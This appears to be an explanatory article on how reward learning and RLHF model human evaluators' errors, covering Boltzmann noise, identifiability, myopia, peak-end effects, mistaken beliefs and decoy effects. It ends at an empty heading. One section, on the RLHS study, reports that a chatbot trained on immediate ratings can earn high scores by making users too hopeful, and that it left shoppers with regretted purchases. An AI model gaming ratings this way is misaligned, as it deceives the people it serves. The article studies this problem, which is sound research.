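# Random noise and systematic error in models of human evaluators

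## Learning a reward from human judgments, and the one-number model of error

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose, rate or demonstrate. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and a computer system can then learn to act in ways that make the number high. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write such a function by hand. For example, most people can recognize a helpful answer or a good backflip, but nobody has a formula for either.

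The *evaluator* is the person whose choices, ratings or demonstrations are used for learning. The *true reward* is the function that scores outcomes as that person would want on reflection, and the *learned reward* is the estimate of it. Outside simulations nobody observes the true reward, so the designer has to assume how evaluators' behavior, including their mistakes, relates to what they want, and use that assumption to infer the true reward from their behavior. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most methods for learning from demonstrations assume either that people act optimally or that they follow one of two closely related random rules under which better actions are more likely. The random rules need only one number to describe how error-prone a person is.

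### From judgments to a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Their difficulty was that many rewards fit the same behavior, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior.

Real demonstrations are not optimal either. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) handled both problems in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and defined its reward as a weighted sum of these counts, with unknown weights. They assumed that a driver takes a route with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward,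 and adjusted the weights until the model's predicted routes had the same average counts as the drivers' actual routes. These weights also make the recorded trips most probable. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a rule that always predicts the fastest route.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mostly uses comparisons, each a judgment that one of two options is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors picked the better clip, called a tie, or passed. A neural network learned to give each moment a reward so that the preferred clips had higher totals. A policy, or rule for acting, trained on those predicted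 rewards, and its behavior supplied new clips to compare. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to backflip.

With language models, the evaluator compares two answers to the same prompt, and the network that learns to score answers is called the *reward model*. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning as the standard approach, alongside newer methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons. The direct methods must still account for how people err, since they also have to turn a choice into evidence about quality.

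In all of these cases, a likelihood model gives the probability of each human judgment under any candidate reward. A fitting procedure finds the reward that makes the actual judgments probable, and a policy is trained on that reward. The likelihood model represents the evaluator's mistakes. If it doesn't account for a particular mistake, the procedure can fit that mistake only by changing the reward.

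### The Boltzmann model and the flip rate

The usual likelihood is the Boltzmann model. An evaluator who faces a set of options picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′)),

where r is the reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably higher reward leads to being chosen. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option takes all the probability. With two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley-Terry model,

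P(first over second) = σ(βΔr), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)),

where Δr is the reward of the first option minus that of the second. Only the gap matters. Researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it at some customary value, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out.

Under Bradley-Terry, mistakes die away as the gap widens. A second one-number model lacks that property. The *flip rate* ε is the probability that a label comes out reversed whatever the options are, because someone misread the question or hit the wrong key. Joined to the first model it gives

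P = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(βΔr).

Christiano and colleagues used this combination. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, which equals a flip rate of 5% because half of the random answers are correct anyway. They reasoned that people have some constant chance of error that does not fall to zero however large the difference in reward.

The table gives the probability that the evaluator picks the better option.

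| β | Gap of 1, no flips | Gap of 1, ε = 5% | Gap of 3, no flips | Gap of 3, ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.0% | 81.8% | 78.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | over 99.99% | 95.0% |

Even a small flip rate reduces how much one bad label can shift the estimated scores. Suppose the current estimate puts answer A ahead of answer B by 10, with β = 1, and a label arrives that favors B. Without flips, that label has a probability of about 0.00005, and its contribution to the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) is 10. The fitting procedure can reduce that loss a great deal by moving the two scores closer together. With ε = 5%, the same label has a probability of about 0.05 and a loss of 3, and moving the scores slightly barely changes that loss because a random flip already accounts for the label.

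A model that uses either number alone, or both as fixed settings, can be called a *scalar noise model*. It describes how often evaluators choose worse options, but not which worse options they choose.

Learning from demonstrations also requires the modeler to decide which options the demonstrator had. An evaluator comparing two options sees both, but a demonstrator chooses from an unstated set, perhaps every route that the road network allows. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has probability one third. If the driver chooses turn by turn, the route with its own first turn has probability one half and the other two have a quarter each. The predicted behavior differs even though the reward and β are the same.

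### Where the formula came from

The idea dates to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the observation that one observer, shown the same pair of handwriting specimens on different occasions, will give different verdicts. He proposed that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks the specimen whose impression is higher at that moment. In his model, the fluctuations follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the ratio form of the choice rule differently, from an axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available.

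The economist Daniel McFadden connected the formula to utility theory in 1974. In his model, a person's utility for an option is the sum of a part that the analyst can predict and a part that the analyst cannot see, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the unseen parts are independent and follow a skewed distribution called the Gumbel, the exponential formula follows exactly. The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on McFadden's award shows that the parameter corresponding to β is then inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the unseen part.

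That paper also distinguishes two interpretations of the randomness. Thurstone and Luce placed it in the person. For McFadden, the person chooses deterministically, and the randomness represents what the analyst does not know, including differences of taste within the population. This distinction is easy to forget in RLHF, where one dataset usually pools many evaluators. A low β fitted to such a dataset may mean that each evaluator is inconsistent, or that each is consistent but they disagree with one another.

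McFadden tested the approach by forecasting use of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it opened around San Francisco. The official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and in 1975 the share was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. The models overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. An evaluator model can therefore predict the total almost perfectly and still be wrong in several ways about what people care about. These errors matter in reward learning because the policy will optimize the model's estimate of what people care about.

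### The argument from maximum entropy

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a reason to use the Boltzmann distribution for reward learning. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough, and formalize it as a constraint that the evaluator's expected reward falls short of the best available by some fixed amount. Many probability distributions meet that constraint. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out one, because any other would assume information that the modeler does not have. This is the Boltzmann distribution, with β fixed by the size of the shortfall. β is infinite if there is no shortfall, zero if the shortfall equals that of a random chooser, and negative if it is larger.

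Suppose three options have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and an evaluator's choices have an average reward of 1.5. The evaluator might choose the best option half the time and the middle one otherwise, or the best three times in four and the worst otherwise. The maximum entropy distribution with the same average gives the options probabilities of about 12%, 27% and 62%, which is the Boltzmann model with β near 0.83.

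The derivation shows what to assume when the average shortfall is the only thing the modeler knows. It is not evidence that people behave this way, and the same reasoning gives a different model when the modeler knows more. Suppose the modeler also knows that evaluators choose longer answers than true reward would warrant. The average length of the chosen answer then becomes a second constraint, and the maximum-entropy solution becomes proportional to exp(βr(c) + λ·length(c)), where λ sets how strongly length affects the choice.

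### What comparisons cannot separate

In every formula above, β and the reward appear only as a product. A reward gap of 2 at β = 1, a gap of 1 at β = 2 and a gap of 4 at β = 0.5 all give the better option an 88% chance of being chosen, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons therefore identify βr only up to an additive constant, and cannot separate how noisy a person is from how much better one option is.

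Thurstone already knew this. The origin of the scale was arbitrary, and the spread of the observer's own fluctuations served as the unit of length. Modern methods pick other conventions:

- Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to zero mean and constant spread.
- *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model as the case in which the noise has a logistic distribution with its scale set to one.
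- *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights on the parts of the reward to be non-negative and sum to one, after which the data can determine a noise level, provided the comparisons vary enough.

A convention makes the numbers unique but adds no facts about the evaluator. Data on how strongly people prefer an answer does not fix the zero point either. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses such data, recovers utilities only up to a shift, and only among items that similar comparisons connect. If evaluators have compared poems only with poems, their labels do not show how a good poem ranks against a good piece of code.

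Ambiguity in a learned reward is often harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that it is a problem only if the candidate rewards lead to different results in use. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, when β is known, Boltzmann demonstrations determine the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward fixed. Neither changes which policy is best in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but the second can in an environment where the same actions lead to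 those outcomes with different probabilities.

The scale of the reward matters when the training objective contains a second term, such as a bonus for randomness, because doubling the reward halves the relative weight of the bonus. It matters more when β varies. Suppose one evaluator picks the more concise of two answers 88% of the time and another does so 73% of the time. The first may care twice as much about concision, or the second may be twice as noisy, and a system that must balance their wishes will act differently in the two cases.

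If both β and the evaluator's habits may vary from pair to pair, the data hardly constrain the reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log-odds of each choice as β times the reward gap, plus a default, which is a lean toward one option that has nothing to do with its reward. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1. With β = 1, a reward gap of 1 and no default would explain this, but so would a gap of 0 with a default of 1, or a gap of −1, where B is the better answer, with a default of 2. The paper proves that suitable defaults can make any reward fit any set of comparison probabilities. Neither more labels of the same kind nor a bigger reward model helps, but restricting the defaults or adding information from outside the comparisons does. Ghosal and colleagues get such information by first asking people to judge according to a reward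 the experimenters give them, which shows how those people err when the right answer is known.

### Noise and structured error

*Noise* is error that does not depend on anything identifiable about the options or the situation. The standard example is Thurstone's observer, who prefers one handwriting specimen in the morning and the other in the afternoon for no discoverable reason.

A *structured error* is a departure from the true reward that depends on something identifiable, such as length, delay, order or the other options shown. For example, McFadden's essay in Access Magazine reports that travelers weigh out-of-pocket costs such as parking charges more heavily than indirect ones such as the depreciation of their car. A route planner that learned its reward from those travelers' choices would send them miles out of their way to save a parking fee, and the wear on the car could cost them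 more than the fee. Calling this an error assumes that the travelers, on reflection, would weigh both kinds of cost equally, dollar for dollar. Their choices alone cannot confirm that, for the reason that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives.

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed model of the evaluator and how the evaluator judges. A Boltzmann model with the wrong β is misspecified, and so is one with a well-fitted β applied to people who favor whichever option they saw first. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticize most work on learning from human feedback for assuming that people are noisy but unbiased, which they call plainly wrong. They want models that vary with the person, the context, and time. They concede that the simple model is still used because it keeps the learning problem tractable, and that realistic models will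 probably make the problem harder.

A scalar noise model can't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. Suppose two evaluators each judge 100 pairs of answers, with a true reward gap of 1 in every pair, and each chooses the worse answer 27 times. The first evaluator's mistakes are random, while the second's all occur on pairs where the worse answer is longer. The noise model gives both evaluators the same reliability estimate, β ≈ 1. But a reward model can still learn about the true reward from the first evaluator's labels, while the second's would teach it to reward length itself.

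*Regret* measures the damage as the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Evaluators can make many kinds of structured error. Nobody can model them all, and most are probably harmless for any given task, so the practical question is which wrong assumption about the evaluator causes the most regret.

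## Errors in judging events over time: myopia, peaks and mistaken beliefs

Many judgments concern things that unfold over time, such as a car journey, a robot's movements or advice whose results appear weeks later. To judge them well, an evaluator has to predict what each action leads to, value the outcomes, and weigh near ones against distant ones. People make characteristic mistakes at each step. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, write these mistakes as changes to one equation, so that a researcher can simulate them or build them into a likelihood model.

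### The Bellman equation and its altered forms

The Bellman equation defines the value V of a situation, or state, s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′) [r + γV(s′)].

A state is worth as much as the best action available in it. An action is worth the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states and weighted by their probabilities P(s′). The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward n steps away count for γⁿ of its size. A planner can start with V = 0 everywhere and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

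The Boltzmann model replaces the maximum with a random choice that favors better actions. Other errors change other parts of the equation.

| Error | Part that changes | Version in Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia, as steep discounting | Discount factor | A smaller γ |
| Myopia, as a short horizon | Number of repetitions | Stop after h steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Form of the discounting | (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) |
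| Peak weighting | Sum of present and future | The larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) |
| Optimism | Probabilities | P(s′) times exp(ω(r + γV(s′))), rescaled to sum to 1 |
| Illusion of control | Probabilities | P(s′) to the power n, rescaled to sum to 1 |
| Loss aversion | Rewards | log(1 + r) for gains, −c·log(1 − r) for losses |

Each formula simplifies a finding from psychology or behavioral economics, and some of them miss the part of the finding that made it famous.

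### Myopia and hyperbolic discounting

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 now and option B gives a reward of 3 after five steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is worth 3 × 0.9⁵ = 1.77, more than A. With a factor of 0.7, B is worth only 0.50, so an evaluator with that factor picks A. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 and no random error would then infer that B's reward is below 1.69, the value at which the two options would be equally good.

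Allowing for noise doesn't fix this. Suppose the evaluator follows the Boltzmann model, and the learner knows β and A's payoff. After many choices, the learner's estimate of B's payoff settles at 3 × (0.7/0.9)⁵ = 0.85. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

Warner and Pleeter (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, found steep discounting with large sums at stake. In the early 1990s the US military offered more than 65,000 departing service members a choice between a lump sum and an annuity. The lump sum was the better deal only for people who discounted the future by more than 17% a year, yet most of the service members took it. But some may have had debts to pay or doubted that the annuity payments would continue, in which case their choices overstate their impatience.

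An evaluator with a short horizon ignores distant rewards altogether, whereas a low discount factor only reduces their weight. If the evaluator looks only four steps ahead, B is worth nothing to them whether its reward is 3 or 300, so their choice carries no information about the size of that reward.

Under hyperbolic discounting, value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency* (Thaler, 1981) asked people how much they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

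This pattern can make people change their minds as a reward approaches. Suppose value equals the payoff divided by one plus the delay, and an evaluator compares option A, which pays 1 now, with option B, which pays 3 in five steps. The evaluator prefers A, because A is worth 1 and B is worth 3/6 = 0.5. If both options are delayed by ten more steps, the evaluator prefers B, because B is worth 3/16 and A is worth 1/11. A constant discount factor can't produce this switch, since the extra delay shrinks both values by the same proportion. A learner that assumes a constant discount factor would have to treat the inconsistency as noise.

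The recursive formula in the table can't produce the switch either. Under it, a reward R that is n steps away is worth R/(1 + nkR), so adding the same delay to two single rewards never changes which is worth more. The formula also makes large rewards lose a bigger share of their value than small ones, whereas Thaler found that people discount large sums less steeply. To capture reversals, a model needs to measure delay from the moment of judgment.

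How strongly people favor the present seems to depend on what they are waiting for. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) found that participants gave the present little extra weight when dividing money between dates, and clearly more when dividing tedious tasks. Discount rates fitted to choices about money may therefore be poor predictors of how evaluators weigh an answer's delayed usefulness.

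### Peaks and endings

People who look back on an experience give a lot of weight to its most intense moment and its end, and little to how long it lasted. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes one of the founding experiments. Participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Later they repeated this, but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) report in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* that 22 of 32 people, asked which trial to repeat, chose the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the short trial and more.

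*From Experience to Memory* recounts another early study, in which people moved a slider to record their feelings during short, plotless films. An average of their feelings at the peak and in the final moments best predicted how they later rated each film as a whole.

The peak-end effect has limits. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, average discomfort during a demanding task helped predict what participants remembered, as did the peak and the end, but total discomfort did not. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the influence of peak and end weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. It also cites a study of whole days, in which the duration-weighted average was the best predictor and people largely ignored the ending.

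For reward learning, neglect of duration matters mainly when the two options differ in length, because the sum and the average always rank clips of equal length the same way but may rank a short robot run and a long one differently. An evaluator might forgive a long stretch of poor behavior because the run ended well.

The peak formula leaves out endings. When α = 1, it values a path at the highest reward expected anywhere along it. For a painful experience, that is the mildest moment, not the worst. The formula may describe expectations better than memories. In *Are Student Teachers’ Overall Expected Emotions Regarding Their Future Life*, trainees' overall forecast of pleasure in the job leaned towards the most pleasant event they expected, while their forecast of discomfort stayed close to the average across events.

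### Distorted probabilities and losses

Optimists overestimate the probability of good outcomes. If a gamble has equal chances of paying 2 and 0, an optimist with ω = 1 puts the chance of winning at 88% and values the gamble at 1.76, so they choose it over a certain 1.5. A learner that assumes the optimist knows the real odds concludes that the prize must be worth more than 3 to them.

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Harris and Hahn (2011), in a paper with the same main title, showed that people who judged their risks perfectly accurately could produce much of this pattern. If a few people have a high risk of a rare disease, they raise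 the average, and most others are right to rate their own risk below it.

The illusion of control is an exaggerated belief in one's power over chance. Chan and colleagues model it by raising the probability of each outcome to a power n, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. In their grid world, a walker on ice moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. If slips to either side are equally likely, a walker with n = 2 believes the intended move succeeds 97% of the time. The walker will go closer to a hole than they should, and a learner that doesn't account for the illusion will infer that they hardly mind falling in.

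Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers and later offered to buy them back. Workers who had picked their own ticket asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had simply been given one. The formula in the table fails here because raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the most likely outcome seem even more likely. In a lottery that outcome is losing, so the ticket would seem worth less. The optimism formula fits Langer's result better. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control*, also found the opposite error: people with a great deal of control underestimate it.

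Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than an equal gain. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated from the choices of 25 graduate students that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, found an average ratio close to 2 across 607 estimates, but Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found a ratio of 1.31.

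As with the travelers and their parking charges, behavior alone can't show that this is an error. Chan and colleagues note that a person with distorted rewards acts exactly like a rational person who really has those rewards. The logarithm also applies to each step separately, with the side effect that one gain of 10 counts as 2.4 but ten gains of 1 count as 6.9 in total.

### What people compare in a clip

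All of these formulas describe someone who plans ahead, and an evaluator who compares two short clips may do something else. The method of Christiano and colleagues assumes that people compare the sum of the rewards inside each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this quantity regret. To keep it apart from the regret that results from acting on a wrong learned reward, it can be called *decision regret*. When actions have predictable results,

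decision regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V assumes the best possible play from that state onward.

Suppose a van starts four steps from its destination and gets a reward of −1 for every step. The first clip shows it driving two steps closer, and the second shows it driving two steps away. Both clips have a reward sum of −2, so the summed-reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. The decision regret of the first clip is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and that of the second is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance of being chosen.

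Knox and colleagues also imagine a car heading for a brick wall. One clip stops just before the crash, and the other shows the car escaping with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards because the car hasn't hit anything yet, but most people would surely choose the second.

To test the two models, they taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards given as dollar amounts, and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on preferences not used for fitting was 0.57 for decision regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made. Decision regret was more accurate than summed reward, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

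The regret model was also better for learning. With small training sets, it more often produced a reward whose best policy was near-optimal in the game. Both models always did so with large training sets.

Knox and colleagues also prove that preferences based on summed reward can fail to reveal what the evaluator wants. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change these preferences between clips of equal length. But if a task ends when a van reaches its destination, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 means the van should avoid the destination forever instead of hurrying there. Preferences based on decision regret do change with the constant, because it alters which decisions are best.

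*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by decision regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learned function then approximates the *advantage* of each action, which is its value minus the value of the best available action. Always taking the action with the highest advantage is still optimal in the original environment, but it may not be in a new one, because advantage depends on where actions lead in the original environment as well as on what the person wants.

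How people compare clips can also change with the question they are asked and the training they receive. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards decision regret, but each version had only nine participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Training people to calculate either quantity had a stronger effect than the wording did in the game where they had practiced. A designer can therefore choose the wording to suit the likelihood model, as well as choosing the model to suit the wording.

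### Mistaken beliefs about what comes next

Decision regret assumes that the evaluator can recognize the best decision. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires a lot of knowledge, and proposes a model between the two that requires less. The assumption also causes problems when the evaluator is confidently wrong.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. The evaluator wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, next to the treasure. The evaluator therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. If the learning algorithm uses the real map and is built on the assumption that the evaluator knows it too, it infers that there is a large reward on the left.

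Marklund and Van Roy would instead score each clip by the sum of its rewards plus the value that the evaluator *expects* from the final state, correctly or not. The learner estimates the rewards and the expectations together. In the example, it attributes the preference for moving left to a high expectation about the left edge, and still assigns the reward to the treasure. Marklund and Van Roy prove that under certain conditions this recovers a reward that ranks long-run outcomes as the evaluator would. The learner can separate beliefs from goals because beliefs affect the score only through the clip's final state. If beliefs could affect every comparison freely, they would be as unconstrained as the defaults in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, and almost any reward would fit the data. The evidence for this model comes from proofs and simulations, not from human choices.

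Evaluators may also have mistaken beliefs about the system they are training. Someone who overestimates a driver's skill, for example, may prefer a fast route along a cliff when a slower route would be safer. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing, then asked both groups to choose between faster and more cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video, and the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence.

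In the grid simulations, underestimating the agent lowered its average return more than overestimating it did. When the agent made no random moves, its average return fell from 7.92 to 3.49 if the evaluator assumed that 10% of its moves were random. When the agent moved at random 30% of the time, its return fell only from −3.70 to −4.07 if the evaluator assumed it made no random moves.

### Judging an answer before its consequences

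For language models, the choice between summed reward and decision regret often makes no difference. The two give identical preference probabilities when both clips start from the same state, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. Comparing two complete answers to one prompt nearly meets these conditions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice does matter when people judge unfinished reasoning, because they imagine how it will continue. The paper reports that training on this assumption gave better results on mathematical benchmarks and preference datasets, which is indirect evidence about how people judge.

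Even a complete answer has consequences that the evaluator hasn't seen. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that a rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the person expects to happen, which the answer itself influences. A system that learns from such ratings can score well by making people too hopeful. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome with a model that isn't given the answer, and show the evaluator the simulated outcome before asking for a rating. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the system can't improve its score by distorting what the evaluator expects.

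They tested this with 200 people who shopped with a chatbot's help. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features that the shop didn't display. There were two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given with hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

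| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, they also did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase served the participant. Because the training ratings came from another language model playing the customer, the experiment shows that people are slow to notice a misleading chatbot, but not that training on their own ratings would have produced one.

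A lower discount factor would misrepresent this error, even though it looks like myopia. The participants cared about the television's resolution before they bought it, and they rated the chatbot highly because they believed what it had told them.

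## Errors that depend on the other options, the order and the starting point

An evaluator's verdict on an answer may depend on which other answers are on the screen, which one came first, or what number the evaluator had in mind before reading. Designers have more control over these influences than over impatience or false beliefs, because they choose the layout and the order.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

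Luce's axiom, that the odds between two options do not depend on the others available, goes by the name *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write it as

P(x | A) / P(y | A) = P(x | B) / P(y | B),

where A and B are any two sets of options that both contain x and y, and P(x | A) is the probability of choosing x from A. The Boltzmann model always satisfies the axiom. Every option in a set has the same sum in its denominator, so the sum cancels from the ratio and leaves exp(β(r(x) − r(y))), which contains nothing about the other options.

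Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The commuter has no reason to prefer either bus, so the axiom requires all three options to be equally likely, which lowers the probability of driving from a half to a third. But a second bus color is no reason to drive less, so the commuter would more plausibly still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. A learner that fits the Boltzmann model with β = 1 to those choices infers that driving is worth 0.69 more than either bus, although it would have inferred no difference from choices between driving and a single bus.

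In *The physics of (ir)rational choice*, Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2019) retell an older version by the economist Gérard Debreu. A listener choosing between a Debussy quartet and a recording of a Beethoven symphony picks Debussy three times in five, and does so for either of two equally good recordings of the symphony. When both recordings are on offer with the quartet, Debussy's share under the axiom falls to three in seven, so someone who prefers Debussy would play Beethoven more often than not.

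### Similarity, attraction and compromise

In both examples, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. This is called the *similarity effect*. Amos Tversky explained it in 1972 with a model called elimination by aspects, in which the chooser picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Important features are more likely to be picked. A commuter who starts with privacy discards both buses, while one who starts with cost discards the car and then has to choose between the buses. Kruis and colleagues note that later experiments confirmed Debreu's intuition.

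A new option can also help the option it resembles. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among products that were each described by two numbers. One six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a beer that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40, which is worse than the first beer but cheaper than the second. Students chose decoys only about 2% of the time, but adding one increased the share who chose the similar, better option by 9.2 percentage points on average, and one car's share rose from 44% to 66%.

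This is the *attraction effect*, or decoy effect. It breaks *regularity*, the rule that adding an option can never raise the share of an existing one, which is a weaker requirement than Luce's axiom. Elimination by aspects obeys regularity, so it can't explain the result. One of several explanations Huber and colleagues suggest is that people compare the options in pairs, as in a tournament. The first beer is certain to beat the decoy, but the second might lose to it.

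Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that the decoy gives people an argument they can defend. In a study of 372 students, 31% chose the cheaper of two beers when there was no decoy, 43% when that beer dominated the decoy, and 19% when the other beer did. In Simonson's fitted model, dominating a decoy multiplied an option's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 normally and by about 5 when students expected to justify their choices to classmates. Asking evaluators to write down their reasons might therefore strengthen this error, though Simonson's evidence comes from choices of beers and cars.

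Simonson's paper also introduced the *compromise effect*, in which an option gains share when it becomes the middle one. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair was chosen by 26% of people when it was an extreme option and 48% when it was the middle one. The average gain across five product categories was 17.5 percentage points, and expecting to have to justify the choice did not significantly change the effect.

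The battery category is especially informative because students always chose between the same two batteries, but some also saw a third that they could not choose.

| Unavailable battery on display | Chose 12 hours, 2% risk of corrosion | Chose 14 hours, 4% risk of corrosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours, 0% risk | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% risk | 40% | 60% |

Simonson and Tversky extended this work in 1992. *Deviations of rational choice* describes one of their experiments, in which 64% of people chose $6 and 36% chose a nice pen. When the experimenters added a plain pen, 52% chose the money, 46% the nice pen and 2% the plain one. Under the Boltzmann model, adding a plain pen that 2% of people chose would have reduced the nice pen's share to 35%. Kruis and colleagues describe another of Simonson and Tversky's experiments, in which people were evenly split between a cheap camera and a mid-priced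 one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, about half still chose the mid-priced one, and the rest chose one of the other two.

One mechanism may not explain both the attraction effect and the compromise effect. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, analyze a rule that scores each option by its average rank across attributes, weighted by how much attention each attribute gets. The rule can produce the attraction effect, since a decoy raises the rank of any option that beats it. But it can't produce the compromise effect, because with two attributes the middle option comes second on both, so its score is the average of the two extremes' scores and can't exceed both.

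### Why changing β does not help

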